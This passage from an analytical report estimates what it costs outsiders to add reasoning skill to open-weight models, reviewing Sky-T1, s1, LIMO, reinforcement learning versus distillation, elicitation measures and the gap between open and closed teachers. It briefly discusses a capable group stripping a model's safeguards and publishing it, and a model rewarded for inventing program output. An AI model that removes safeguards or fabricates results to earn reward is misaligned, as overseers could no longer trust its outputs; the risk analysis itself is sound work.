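In January 2025, a few weeks before s1, the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley announced *Sky-T1*, a reasoning model trained for less than 450 dollars. The announcement included the price in its title. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as in s1, and the teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview. The team discarded traces with wrong answers, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest in a tidier format, and trained on about 17,000 examples, most of them mathematics and coding problems.

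The training took 19 hours on 8 H100s, or 152 processor-hours. Lambda, the cloud company whose prices the team used, listed such machines at $2.99 per processor-hour in early 2025, which puts the cost at about $454. The published figure is therefore about right for the final run, but it excludes all other costs.

| Test | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
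| MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 |

The size of the improvement depends on who measured the starting model. Muennighoff and colleagues list the same instruct model at 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 84.0% on MATH500. Against those figures, Sky-T1's gain on AIME shrinks from 27 points to 17, and its gain on MATH500 disappears. The coding gains on medium and hard problems are more convincing because one team measured the model both before and after training.

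s1's final run used less than a twentieth of the processor time, yet s1 scored higher than Sky-T1 on both mathematics tests and about the same on GPQA Diamond. Spending more on the final run clearly doesn't guarantee a better model. The teacher and the choice of examples were different too, and either could account for the result.

NovaSky got only modest gains from smaller 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. A 14-billion-parameter coding model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.6% to 46.3%, and the small models often produced repetitive output. Size probably doesn't fully explain this, since DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model did well with a much larger training set. But a larger set costs more to produce and train on.

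### What the headline price omits

NovaSky's first 32-billion-parameter attempt used 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Adding coding examples lowered the score to 36.7%. The team then added harder problems of both kinds, and the score recovered. The $450 covers only one of these runs and none of the experiments with smaller models.

For s1, generating the teacher's output would cost more than the final run at today's prices. The teacher, a Google model, wrote traces for 59,029 questions, averaging 3,600 tokens each, or about 212 million tokens. *Models & Pricing* lists what Thinking Machines, an American company, charged in the autumn of 2026 on Tinker, its service for training and running open-weight models. Generating that much text there would cost about 180 dollars with gpt-oss-120b and 5,300 dollars with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger Chinese model. Muennighoff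 and colleagues also had two models attempt more than 50,000 of the questions and a third model grade the attempts. Their comparison run on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours, which would cost about 1,160 dollars today. All of this would probably cost less than a month's pay for one engineer.

Much of that spending went into finding out what works, and the next group doesn't have to repeat it because both teams published their data, code and weights. Someone who wants to redo s1 on a different model can start from the finished set of 1,000 examples, so the 20-dollar figure is close to their whole computing bill.

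The largest inherited cost is pretraining the base model. If the processors ran at 40% of their maximum speed, pretraining Qwen2.5-32B would take about 2.4 million H100-hours and cost about $7 million at the November 2026 price. That excludes Alibaba's research, its failed runs and its later training of the instruct model. It also excludes the cost of the teacher model, which Google has not published. An outsider pays none of these costs but has to wait until somebody else has paid them.

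Usage costs depend on how much the model writes. s1 writes about 7,000 tokens of reasoning for an AIME problem and 3,600 for a GPQA question. On Tinker, 7,000 tokens from a model of similar size would cost about 4 cents. That would matter to a company serving millions of users, but a single user could make a hundred attempts for about 4 dollars. Saving money in training can raise this cost. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, the model wrote almost 21,000 tokens per AIME problem and solved 30% of them instead of 50%. Few of the shortened examples reached an answer, so the model was slow to stop reasoning.

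### Prices in late 2026

Processor rental has not become cheaper since these projects. Renting an H100 cost almost the same in November 2026 as on Lambda's list in early 2025, and in the spring of 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the rental price had risen by 40%. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October, against a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices, s1's final run would cost $19 and $24 respectively.

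The bigger change is that outsiders no longer need to manage the processors. Tinker runs the training on its own machines and charges by the token. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, it trains low-rank adapters that customers can download. The table applies Tinker's prices to the 23.5 million tokens that s1 trained on and to one pass through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the totals are approximate.

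| Model | Parameters, total | Parameters used per token | Dollars per million training tokens | s1's data, dollars | DeepSeek's data, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 9 billion | 9 billion | 1.46 | 34 | 6,300 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 35 billion | 3 billion | 1.18 | 28 | 5,100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 4.10 | 96 | 17,600 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 6.60 | 155 | 28,400 |
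| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 14.58 | 343 | 62,700 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 32.00 | 752 | 137,600 |

For a model of about s1's size, the hosted service costs several times as much as renting processors, but the customer doesn't have to set up or maintain anything. The bill depends far more on the amount of data than on the choice of model. A thousand examples cost less than 1,000 dollars on every model in the table, while 800,000 examples cost thousands of dollars even on the smallest.

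Only the first two models in the table are base models. The other four can already reason at length, so they don't need a first reasoning stage, and their prices only indicate what training at that scale costs. Large base models have also been available, however. Thinking Machines lists DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the base for a chat model with 671 billion parameters, among the models it withdrew in June 2026.

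### A model with several hundred billion parameters

Most of the published cases used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (the "experts") and use only a few for each token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token.

The computation therefore grows much less than the size of the model suggests. Fine-tuning all of GLM-5.3 on s1's examples would take

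$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.35 \times 10^{7}) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

or only about 25% more than s1 needed. Even if the processors reached just 5% of their maximum speed, this would be 32 processor-hours, and the bill would be under 100 dollars.

Memory is the main obstacle, because all the experts have to be loaded even though each token uses only a few. For every parameter, ordinary fine-tuning also stores the direction in which to change it, running averages of earlier changes, and usually a more precise copy. Together these take about 16 bytes per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 0.5 terabytes, which fits on seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3 needs 12 terabytes, or 151 H100s, not counting the intermediate results for long traces.

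H100s usually come in machines of eight, so the job needs at least 19 machines. The software has to divide the model among them and, in layer after layer, send each token to the processors that hold the right experts and collect the results. A slow connection or a badly divided model leaves most processors idle, and one failed machine can stop the run. Few people have experience with this. While a team looks for a fault, it keeps paying rent of about 10,800 dollars a day for 152 processors. The project could easily cost a hundred times as much as the successful run.

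Low-rank adapters sharply reduce the memory requirement, because the trainer can store the frozen weights at 2 bytes each and keep the extra numbers only for the small adapter. GLM-5.3's weights then take about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on 19 H100s. Compressing the frozen weights to half a byte each would reduce them to about 0.4 terabytes, which one machine could hold, at some risk to accuracy. The rule of six also changes, because the trainer no longer has to compute changes to the frozen weights. This removes about two of the six operations, so an adapter for GLM-5.3 would need slightly less computation than s1 did.

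Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the computing power and expertise needed to fine-tune and run the largest open models concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. This seems right for people who have to build their own cluster, but less convincing for customers of a hosted service. One such service, Tinker, opened to the general public in December 2025 and added a trillion-parameter model the same day (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The operator of a hosted service handles its customers' training data, so it could detect and refuse some harmful work, which a company that rents out bare processors has less opportunity to do.

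### Whose costs matter

The framework is the work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. Published in November 2026, it sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They run models with existing software and rely on tools that others have made.
- Skilled developers have a single machine and use public tools for fine-tuning, including low-rank adapters.
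- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model, build agents around it and optimize the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

Sky-T1's final run fit on one machine with eight processors, which a skilled developer could get access to. Full fine-tuning of GLM-5.3 would take at least a professional team. Hosted training makes these tiers less distinct, because a skilled developer can now pay to train an adapter on a model too large for their own machine.

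Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between the tiers more important than any one of them. In their example, a capable group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The same applies to added reasoning skill. One group pays for the project, and everyone else pays only to use the model. The relevant cost for judging a release is therefore the cost to the most able outsider who is willing to publish the result or wants to use it for harm, not the cost to a typical user. When OpenAI modified one of its own open models to test it, it imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

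The group that publishes a model need not intend any harm. NovaSky and the s1 team released their models to help other researchers, and anyone can use them. But the most able outsiders may not be interested in a particular base model, especially if a better reasoning model is already available. A group with harmful aims may also keep its version private, so that ordinary users gain nothing from it.

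Someone who downloads a finished model still has to pay to run it. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter and runs on a single H100, for about 3 dollars an hour. GLM-5.3 needs 19 H100s at that precision, which cost about 56 dollars an hour. If its weights are compressed to half a byte per parameter, one machine with eight H100s would be enough, at 24 dollars an hour. That is affordable for a determined individual, though setting it up takes more skill than running a small model on a laptop. The user doesn't need that skill if someone else hosts the modified model.

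## Is the skill drawn out of the base model or put into it?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that 1,000 examples were enough for s1 because their model had already learned to reason during pretraining. If they are right, fine-tuning draws out a skill that is already in the weights. The alternative is that the skill was in the teacher's traces, and fine-tuning put it into the student.

### The two claims

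Suppose a base model solves some problem with a low probability $p$ on each attempt, and training then makes a solution likely. Training drew the solution out if the base model could already have found it in a realistic number of attempts, and put it in if $p$ was so close to zero that the model would practically never have found it.

"Practically never" needs a number, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes almost every problem, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, therefore set a threshold for the chance of success per attempt, $p$, typically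 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They sample 256 attempts at each problem. If all of them fail, $p$ is below 0.012 with 95% confidence.

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.002$, the model will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand. Researchers therefore compare models at high $k$ to find out what a model could already do before the reasoning training.

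Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats the distinction as a scale. At one end, training makes the model more reliable at something it already does often. Next, training makes rare behavior more common. Further along, search or interaction leads the model to behavior it would have been very unlikely to reach alone. At the far end, improvement requires new information or tools.

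If training mostly draws out skills the base model already has, the danger is in the published weights, and an outsider needs little data and perhaps no teacher to bring out those skills. If training mostly adds new skills, the danger depends on which teachers exist and can grow after the weights are published. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) adds that the barrier is higher and more predictable when a skill has to be taught.

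Training that only draws out a skill the base model already has can still create a new danger in practice. If each answer takes a week in a laboratory to check, a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts is useless, but it becomes useful if training raises its success rate to half.

### A few hundred examples

The idea that reasoning skill is already in the model and only needs drawing out owes much to *LIMO*, by Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1 started from, on 817 mathematics problems chosen from tens of millions. The solutions came from people and from several models, including DeepSeek-R1. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. Its score on GPQA science questions also rose, from 48.0% to 66.7%, although the fine-tuning used only mathematics problems.

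The model did worse when it was trained on larger sets. Its average over ten tests was 49.9% before fine-tuning and 72.8% after training on the 817 examples. Training it instead on 114,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave 58.3%, and training it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the average to 32.3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that good examples work as templates that show the model how to use mathematics it learned in pretraining.

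To test this, they gave the same examples to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size but had weaker mathematics and code in its pretraining data. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500. They don't report its score before this training, so its gain is unknown. But the result is hard to explain if the skill comes mainly from the traces, since both models trained on the same ones.

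LIMO doesn't rule out the possibility that training put some of the skill into the model. The 817 solutions are long, and some came from much stronger models. Their quality also mattered. With the same 500 questions, the best solutions led to a score about 15 points higher on AIME than the worst. The model could have learned new methods from them. A cleaner test would train the model without solutions from a teacher.

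### Training without a teacher

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model learns from its own attempts, with no other model's reasoning to copy. The usual method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage $A_i$ is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) explains that every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

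The correct answer to the earlier question about multiples of 6 that are not divisible by 4 is 83. Suppose the model makes four attempts and answers 83, 125, 125 and 166. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct attempt would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, but the model has to produce it first, because it learns nothing from a group with no correct answers.

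With groups of eight attempts, a problem the model solves 30% of the time yields at least one success in 94% of groups. At a 1% solve rate, this falls to 8%, and at 0.1%, to less than 1%. The model therefore gets almost no practice on the problems where it most needs a new approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) aims to overcome this difficulty.

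### Base models catch up

If reinforcement learning only draws skills out, a base model with enough attempts should solve everything its trained version can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing published models that other teams had trained from Qwen and Llama with the base model each came from. Both models got the same prompts, with no solved examples to help the base model, and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

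With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with images. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

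Training can raise accuracy while lowering pass@k. For example, a base model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 40% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, accuracy rises from 21% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw something like this in one of their own training runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

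Kim and colleagues traced the effect problem by problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Of the MATH500 problems the model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, 83% rose above 128 successes after reinforcement learning. Of those it had solved only one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% dropped to zero. Kim and colleagues explain this by the group arithmetic. Hard problems rarely produce a success, so the easier ones determine how the weights change, and those changes can make rare correct solutions even rarer.

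*What Broke & Why* (2026), a small replication from November 2026 with a similar result, uses 30 problems to compare Qwen3-14B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained version was ahead by 2.1 points at pass@1 and about 4.8 points from pass@4 to pass@16, but behind at pass@64. The experiment cost roughly three dollars, which seems to cover only testing existing models. With 30 problems, a gap of 4.8 points is between one and two problems, so the replication adds little to the larger study beyond a newer model.

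If reinforcement learning merely made a model's existing correct solutions more frequent, fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions should work about as well. Kim and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning the same base model on solutions from its reinforcement-trained version gave 74.2%, almost as high as the 74.8% from reinforcement learning. The trained model's solutions were evidently better in some way, although they were not noticeably longer and did not use words such as "wait" more often.

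### Knowing how and knowing when

One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that the base model can already take each kind of reasoning step, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to take them. Yue and colleagues found direct evidence that the steps are already there. A base model's 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME 2024 problems included long, correct solutions in which the model reconsidered its own work.

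Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea by steering base models without changing their weights. They first used a reasoning model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the base model take such a step when added to its activations. Then, as the base model wrote a solution, a program checked where the reasoning model would have chosen a different token and, at those points, added the vector for the kind of step the reasoning model was about to take.

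When the reasoning models had been trained by reinforcement learning, steering the base models closed an average of 76% of the gap between the two on three mathematics tests. On MATH500, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1% without steering and 81.8% with it, while the reasoning model scored 95.8%. The program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Random vectors made the base models do worse than no steering, so the gain depended on the directions of the original vectors.

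The same method recovered very little with DeepSeek's distilled students, averaging about 8% across the four. The published figure of 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The larger students did better than the smaller ones, perhaps because larger base models can already perform more of the steps that a teacher uses. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation installs new kinds of step or substantially changes existing ones, but they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors. The base model also could not achieve the 76% alone, because the steered model relies on the reasoning model for its timing throughout.

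Another kind of evidence comes from limiting how much training can change a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with an adapter that adjusts the entire model through only 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes). The model's average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters, which gave 55.2%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 16.0%.

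The result the team stresses most, 91% on a set of easy word problems called GSM8K, is less impressive. They give the untrained score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain is either 15 points or about 3. The harder tests are better evidence. Since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, nearly all the mathematics the model uses must have been in the weights that training didn't change. Some of it may have been added after pretraining, because the team started from an instruct model.

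Supervised fine-tuning did much worse under the same limit, needing updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model copying worked solutions has to absorb every detail, relevant or not, while a reward picks out what matters. The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning draws the skill out of the base model, but weaker evidence about distillation, which most outsiders use. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) covers a broader range of tasks. In its experiments, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

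Hwang and colleagues found that, in distillation, student models learned as well from reasoning traces with the middle removed as from full traces. They think the students fill in the missing steps from what they already know.

### What a teacher adds

Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Its pass@k stayed clearly above that of its base model at every $k$ they tried. More attempts had let base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning, but did not let the base model catch up with this one.

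Kim and colleagues asked whether the teacher's style of reasoning or its knowledge explains how distillation widens what a model can do. They distilled their own student using only questions that the base model could already solve occasionally. The student's overall accuracy improved, but the range of problems it could solve did not, and it did worse on the hardest ones, as also happens with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's published student improved in both accuracy and range. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens what a model can do only when it brings new knowledge. But DeepSeek's student had trained on about 800,000 examples, so the amount of data may also have mattered.

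Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight base models from three families, giving each model the same questions for distillation as for reinforcement learning. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through reinforcement learning (the smallest student had a smaller teacher). Because their computing power was limited, they combined the two methods only for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

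| Base model | Before | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | |
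| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than distillation in seven of the eight models, and using both in sequence worked best wherever the team tried it. Combining them added about a point or less for the Qwen models and 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma.

At high $k$ the order reversed, and distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did. Javaheri and colleagues suggest this is because of what each method penalizes. Distillation heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote. The student therefore has to spread its probability over all the teacher's ways of solving a problem, and some of that probability lands on wrong answers in between. In reinforcement learning, a single reliable route to the answer gets the full reward, so the model can abandon the others. The distilled model is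 less accurate on one attempt but succeeds occasionally on more problems, and GRPO depends on those occasional successes. They call part of this explanation speculative, but it fits the results for the combined training.

The exception is Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model that tends to answer by writing a short program and then inventing the program's output. The invented output is often correct, so reinforcement learning rewarded the habit and made it worse. The student stopped writing programs after training on the teacher's traces, which contained none.

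These results seem to contradict DeepSeek's, in which a distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its reinforcement-trained counterpart by 26 points on AIME. Much of the difference comes from the teachers. DeepSeek's student learned from a far larger and stronger model, while the teacher here was a mid-sized model trained by the same reinforcement learning on similar problems, so it could teach a student less that the student could not have found on its own. How much skill distillation adds therefore depends heavily on the gap between teacher and student.

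### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the evidence that the skill is drawn out of the base model comes from Qwen models, including LIMO, the 13-parameter experiment and the November 2026 replication. Javaheri and colleagues point to research in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards were faulty. Faulty rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so this strengthens the case that those models already had the skill, but it also makes them a poor guide to other models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen at every scale, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The crossing of the pass@k curves is better supported, because Yue and colleagues also found it in a Llama model.

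Lucky guesses are a problem for any result at high $k$. Someone guessing at random among the thousand possible AIME answers would have a 12% chance of getting a given problem right in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model gives more varied answers than a trained one, so it has more chances to be lucky. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024 after they set aside one unclear case. These results are reassuring but cover few problems. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, since a program that passes a set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

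The result may also depend on how long training lasts. Two 2026 papers, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite the ProRL project as evidence against a fixed limit. After prolonged reinforcement learning, the ProRL model solved some problems that the base model had not solved in extensive sampling, though progress stopped on other tasks. A limit observed after a few hundred training steps may therefore not apply to the method in general.

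A model that has stopped improving under reinforcement learning can improve further using only the correct answers to problems. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters by GRPO on a number puzzle until it stopped improving. He then trained a copy to work backwards, writing the reasoning that leads to a given answer, and fine-tuned the original on that reasoning. On puzzles the original had solved at most a quarter of the time, pass@1 rose from 8% to 19%. The new information came from the answers, not from a stronger model. More GRPO on new puzzles raised pass@1 slightly higher, to 23%, but scored lower at pass@8 and pass@32. The method works best when the answer reveals much of the solution, and the gains on ordinary word problems were smaller.

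An older study reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about copying a stronger model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT took on its style and followed instructions better, but did not improve much in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these shortcomings. The paper recommended building better base models.

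Training on reasoning traces has overturned part of that conclusion. Distilled students now improve greatly on mathematics and coding tests that a model can't pass through style alone. Between 2023 and 2025, students began to train on the full working and not just the reply, and base models became much better. LIMO compared two generations of Qwen and found that the older model did poorly even with excellent traces, which suggests that the better base models were essential. The finding about facts has held up better, because a thousand mathematics traces contain few facts that a model doesn't already know.

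The experiments suggest that short runs of reinforcement learning draw out skill the base model already has, and that distillation both draws out skill and adds it. Distillation with a small training set like s1's probably works mostly by drawing out existing skill. Training on hundreds of thousands of traces from a much stronger teacher adds more new skill.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two base models each score 10% on a test of 100 problems. Model A solves every problem one time in ten, while model B always solves the same ten problems and never the others. A developer who reports only pass@1 would describe them as equally capable. After the same reasoning stage, A might solve nearly everything, while B might still solve ten problems.

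Something close to this has happened with Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which start within a point of each other in the table above, at 64.5% and 65.2%. After distillation from the same teacher, they score 71.6% and 84.7%. An evaluator might have expected the second model's larger gain from its size and specialization, but not from its starting score.

The simplest test that could tell such models apart before release is to sample more. With 64 attempts per problem, A would solve 99.9% of the problems and B would still solve 10%. This takes little compute and no training, but it requires an automatic way to check answers. It also can't show what a teacher would add, because a model that fails all 64 attempts might still learn the solution from the teacher's traces.

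A short trial fine-tune covers that case. Its result is more informative if the developer records how quickly the model learns as well as its final score. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure for this, excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much general information the model absorbed from the data. Suppose two models start at a loss of 3 bits and end at 0.5. One drops to 0.5 after a single example, so it has absorbed 2.5 bits. The other's loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples, so it has absorbed about 1,250 bits. The first model almost certainly had the skill already and only needed to learn what the task was, while the second had to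 learn the skill itself.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the measure on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Drawing out a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. A developer who found a low figure for a dangerous skill would have reason to think that outsiders could draw it out with very little effort.

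A trial can still miss a skill if the testers choose poor examples. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. The result also applies only to the teacher that wrote the traces, so a developer could repeat the trial with several teachers of increasing strength. If the score levels off, a better teacher would probably add little, but if it is still rising with the strongest teacher available, the developer should expect it to rise further after release.

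## Where outsiders get reasoning traces

DeepSeek's distilled student models all scored below their teacher, so how much reasoning skill an outsider can add by distillation depends on which teachers they can use. Some teachers are open-weight models that anyone can run. Others are closed, and their providers forbid customers to train competing models on the output. Outsiders can also download traces that someone else has published.

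### Open teachers and public collections

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT license and stated that users may distill other models from it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B came out under the Apache 2.0 license, which also puts no limit on training with a model's output. Meta's license for Llama 3, from April 2024, was stricter and barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. Three months later, the license for Llama 3.1 allowed this on condition that the new model's name begin with "Llama". Such terms matter to a company or university that wants to publish a student model, but they won't stop someone who is planning a serious crime.

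Whoever runs an open teacher also gets every token of the trace and the teacher's probabilities at each position, which are needed to train a student to match the teacher's full distribution. No provider can cap requests, change the output or withdraw the model.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open-weight releases and finds that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. DeepSeek didn't release its 800,000 examples either, but outsiders could run R1 and soon made their own. The 114,000 R1 traces that Ye and colleagues tried came from one such effort.

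Several teams have published their traces, and the 1.2 million examples that Guha and colleagues assembled are free to download. But those traces came from QwQ-32B, a model from early 2025, and about 70% of them are about mathematics. Anyone who wants traces from a newer teacher model or on a different subject has to generate them.

Reasoning traces from open models can be as useful for training as those from closed ones. The s1 student model did at least as well when trained on traces from R1 as it did on traces from a closed Google model.

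### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still stronger than the best open ones, and several groups have measured the gap as a delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

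The delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Raschka made his calculation 29 days later. He cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. That matters less for distillation than for a race between companies, because outsiders ordinarily can't use a private model as a teacher.

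Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla used data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open models did, and the length that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. The delay is the time closed models needed to grow by that factor:

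$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

The largest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. It separates public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
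| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

One plausible reason for the longer delay on private benchmarks is that developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, only for public tests. If open developers do this more than closed developers do, the public figures make their models look better than they are. The private figure may then better reflect general ability, although it predates the two most recent Kimi models.

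The measures also show different trends. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

None of these figures directly measures how well a model teaches. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 despite lower test scores, so an open model three months behind on an index might produce traces just as useful as the leader's. The delay is best read as a rough guide to how hard a problem a teacher can solve, which limits the correct solutions a student can copy from it.

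### What a closed model's output teaches

Providers of closed reasoning models usually withhold the full trace and show customers only a summary or the answer. How much this protects the closed model depends on how much a student model can learn from that output.

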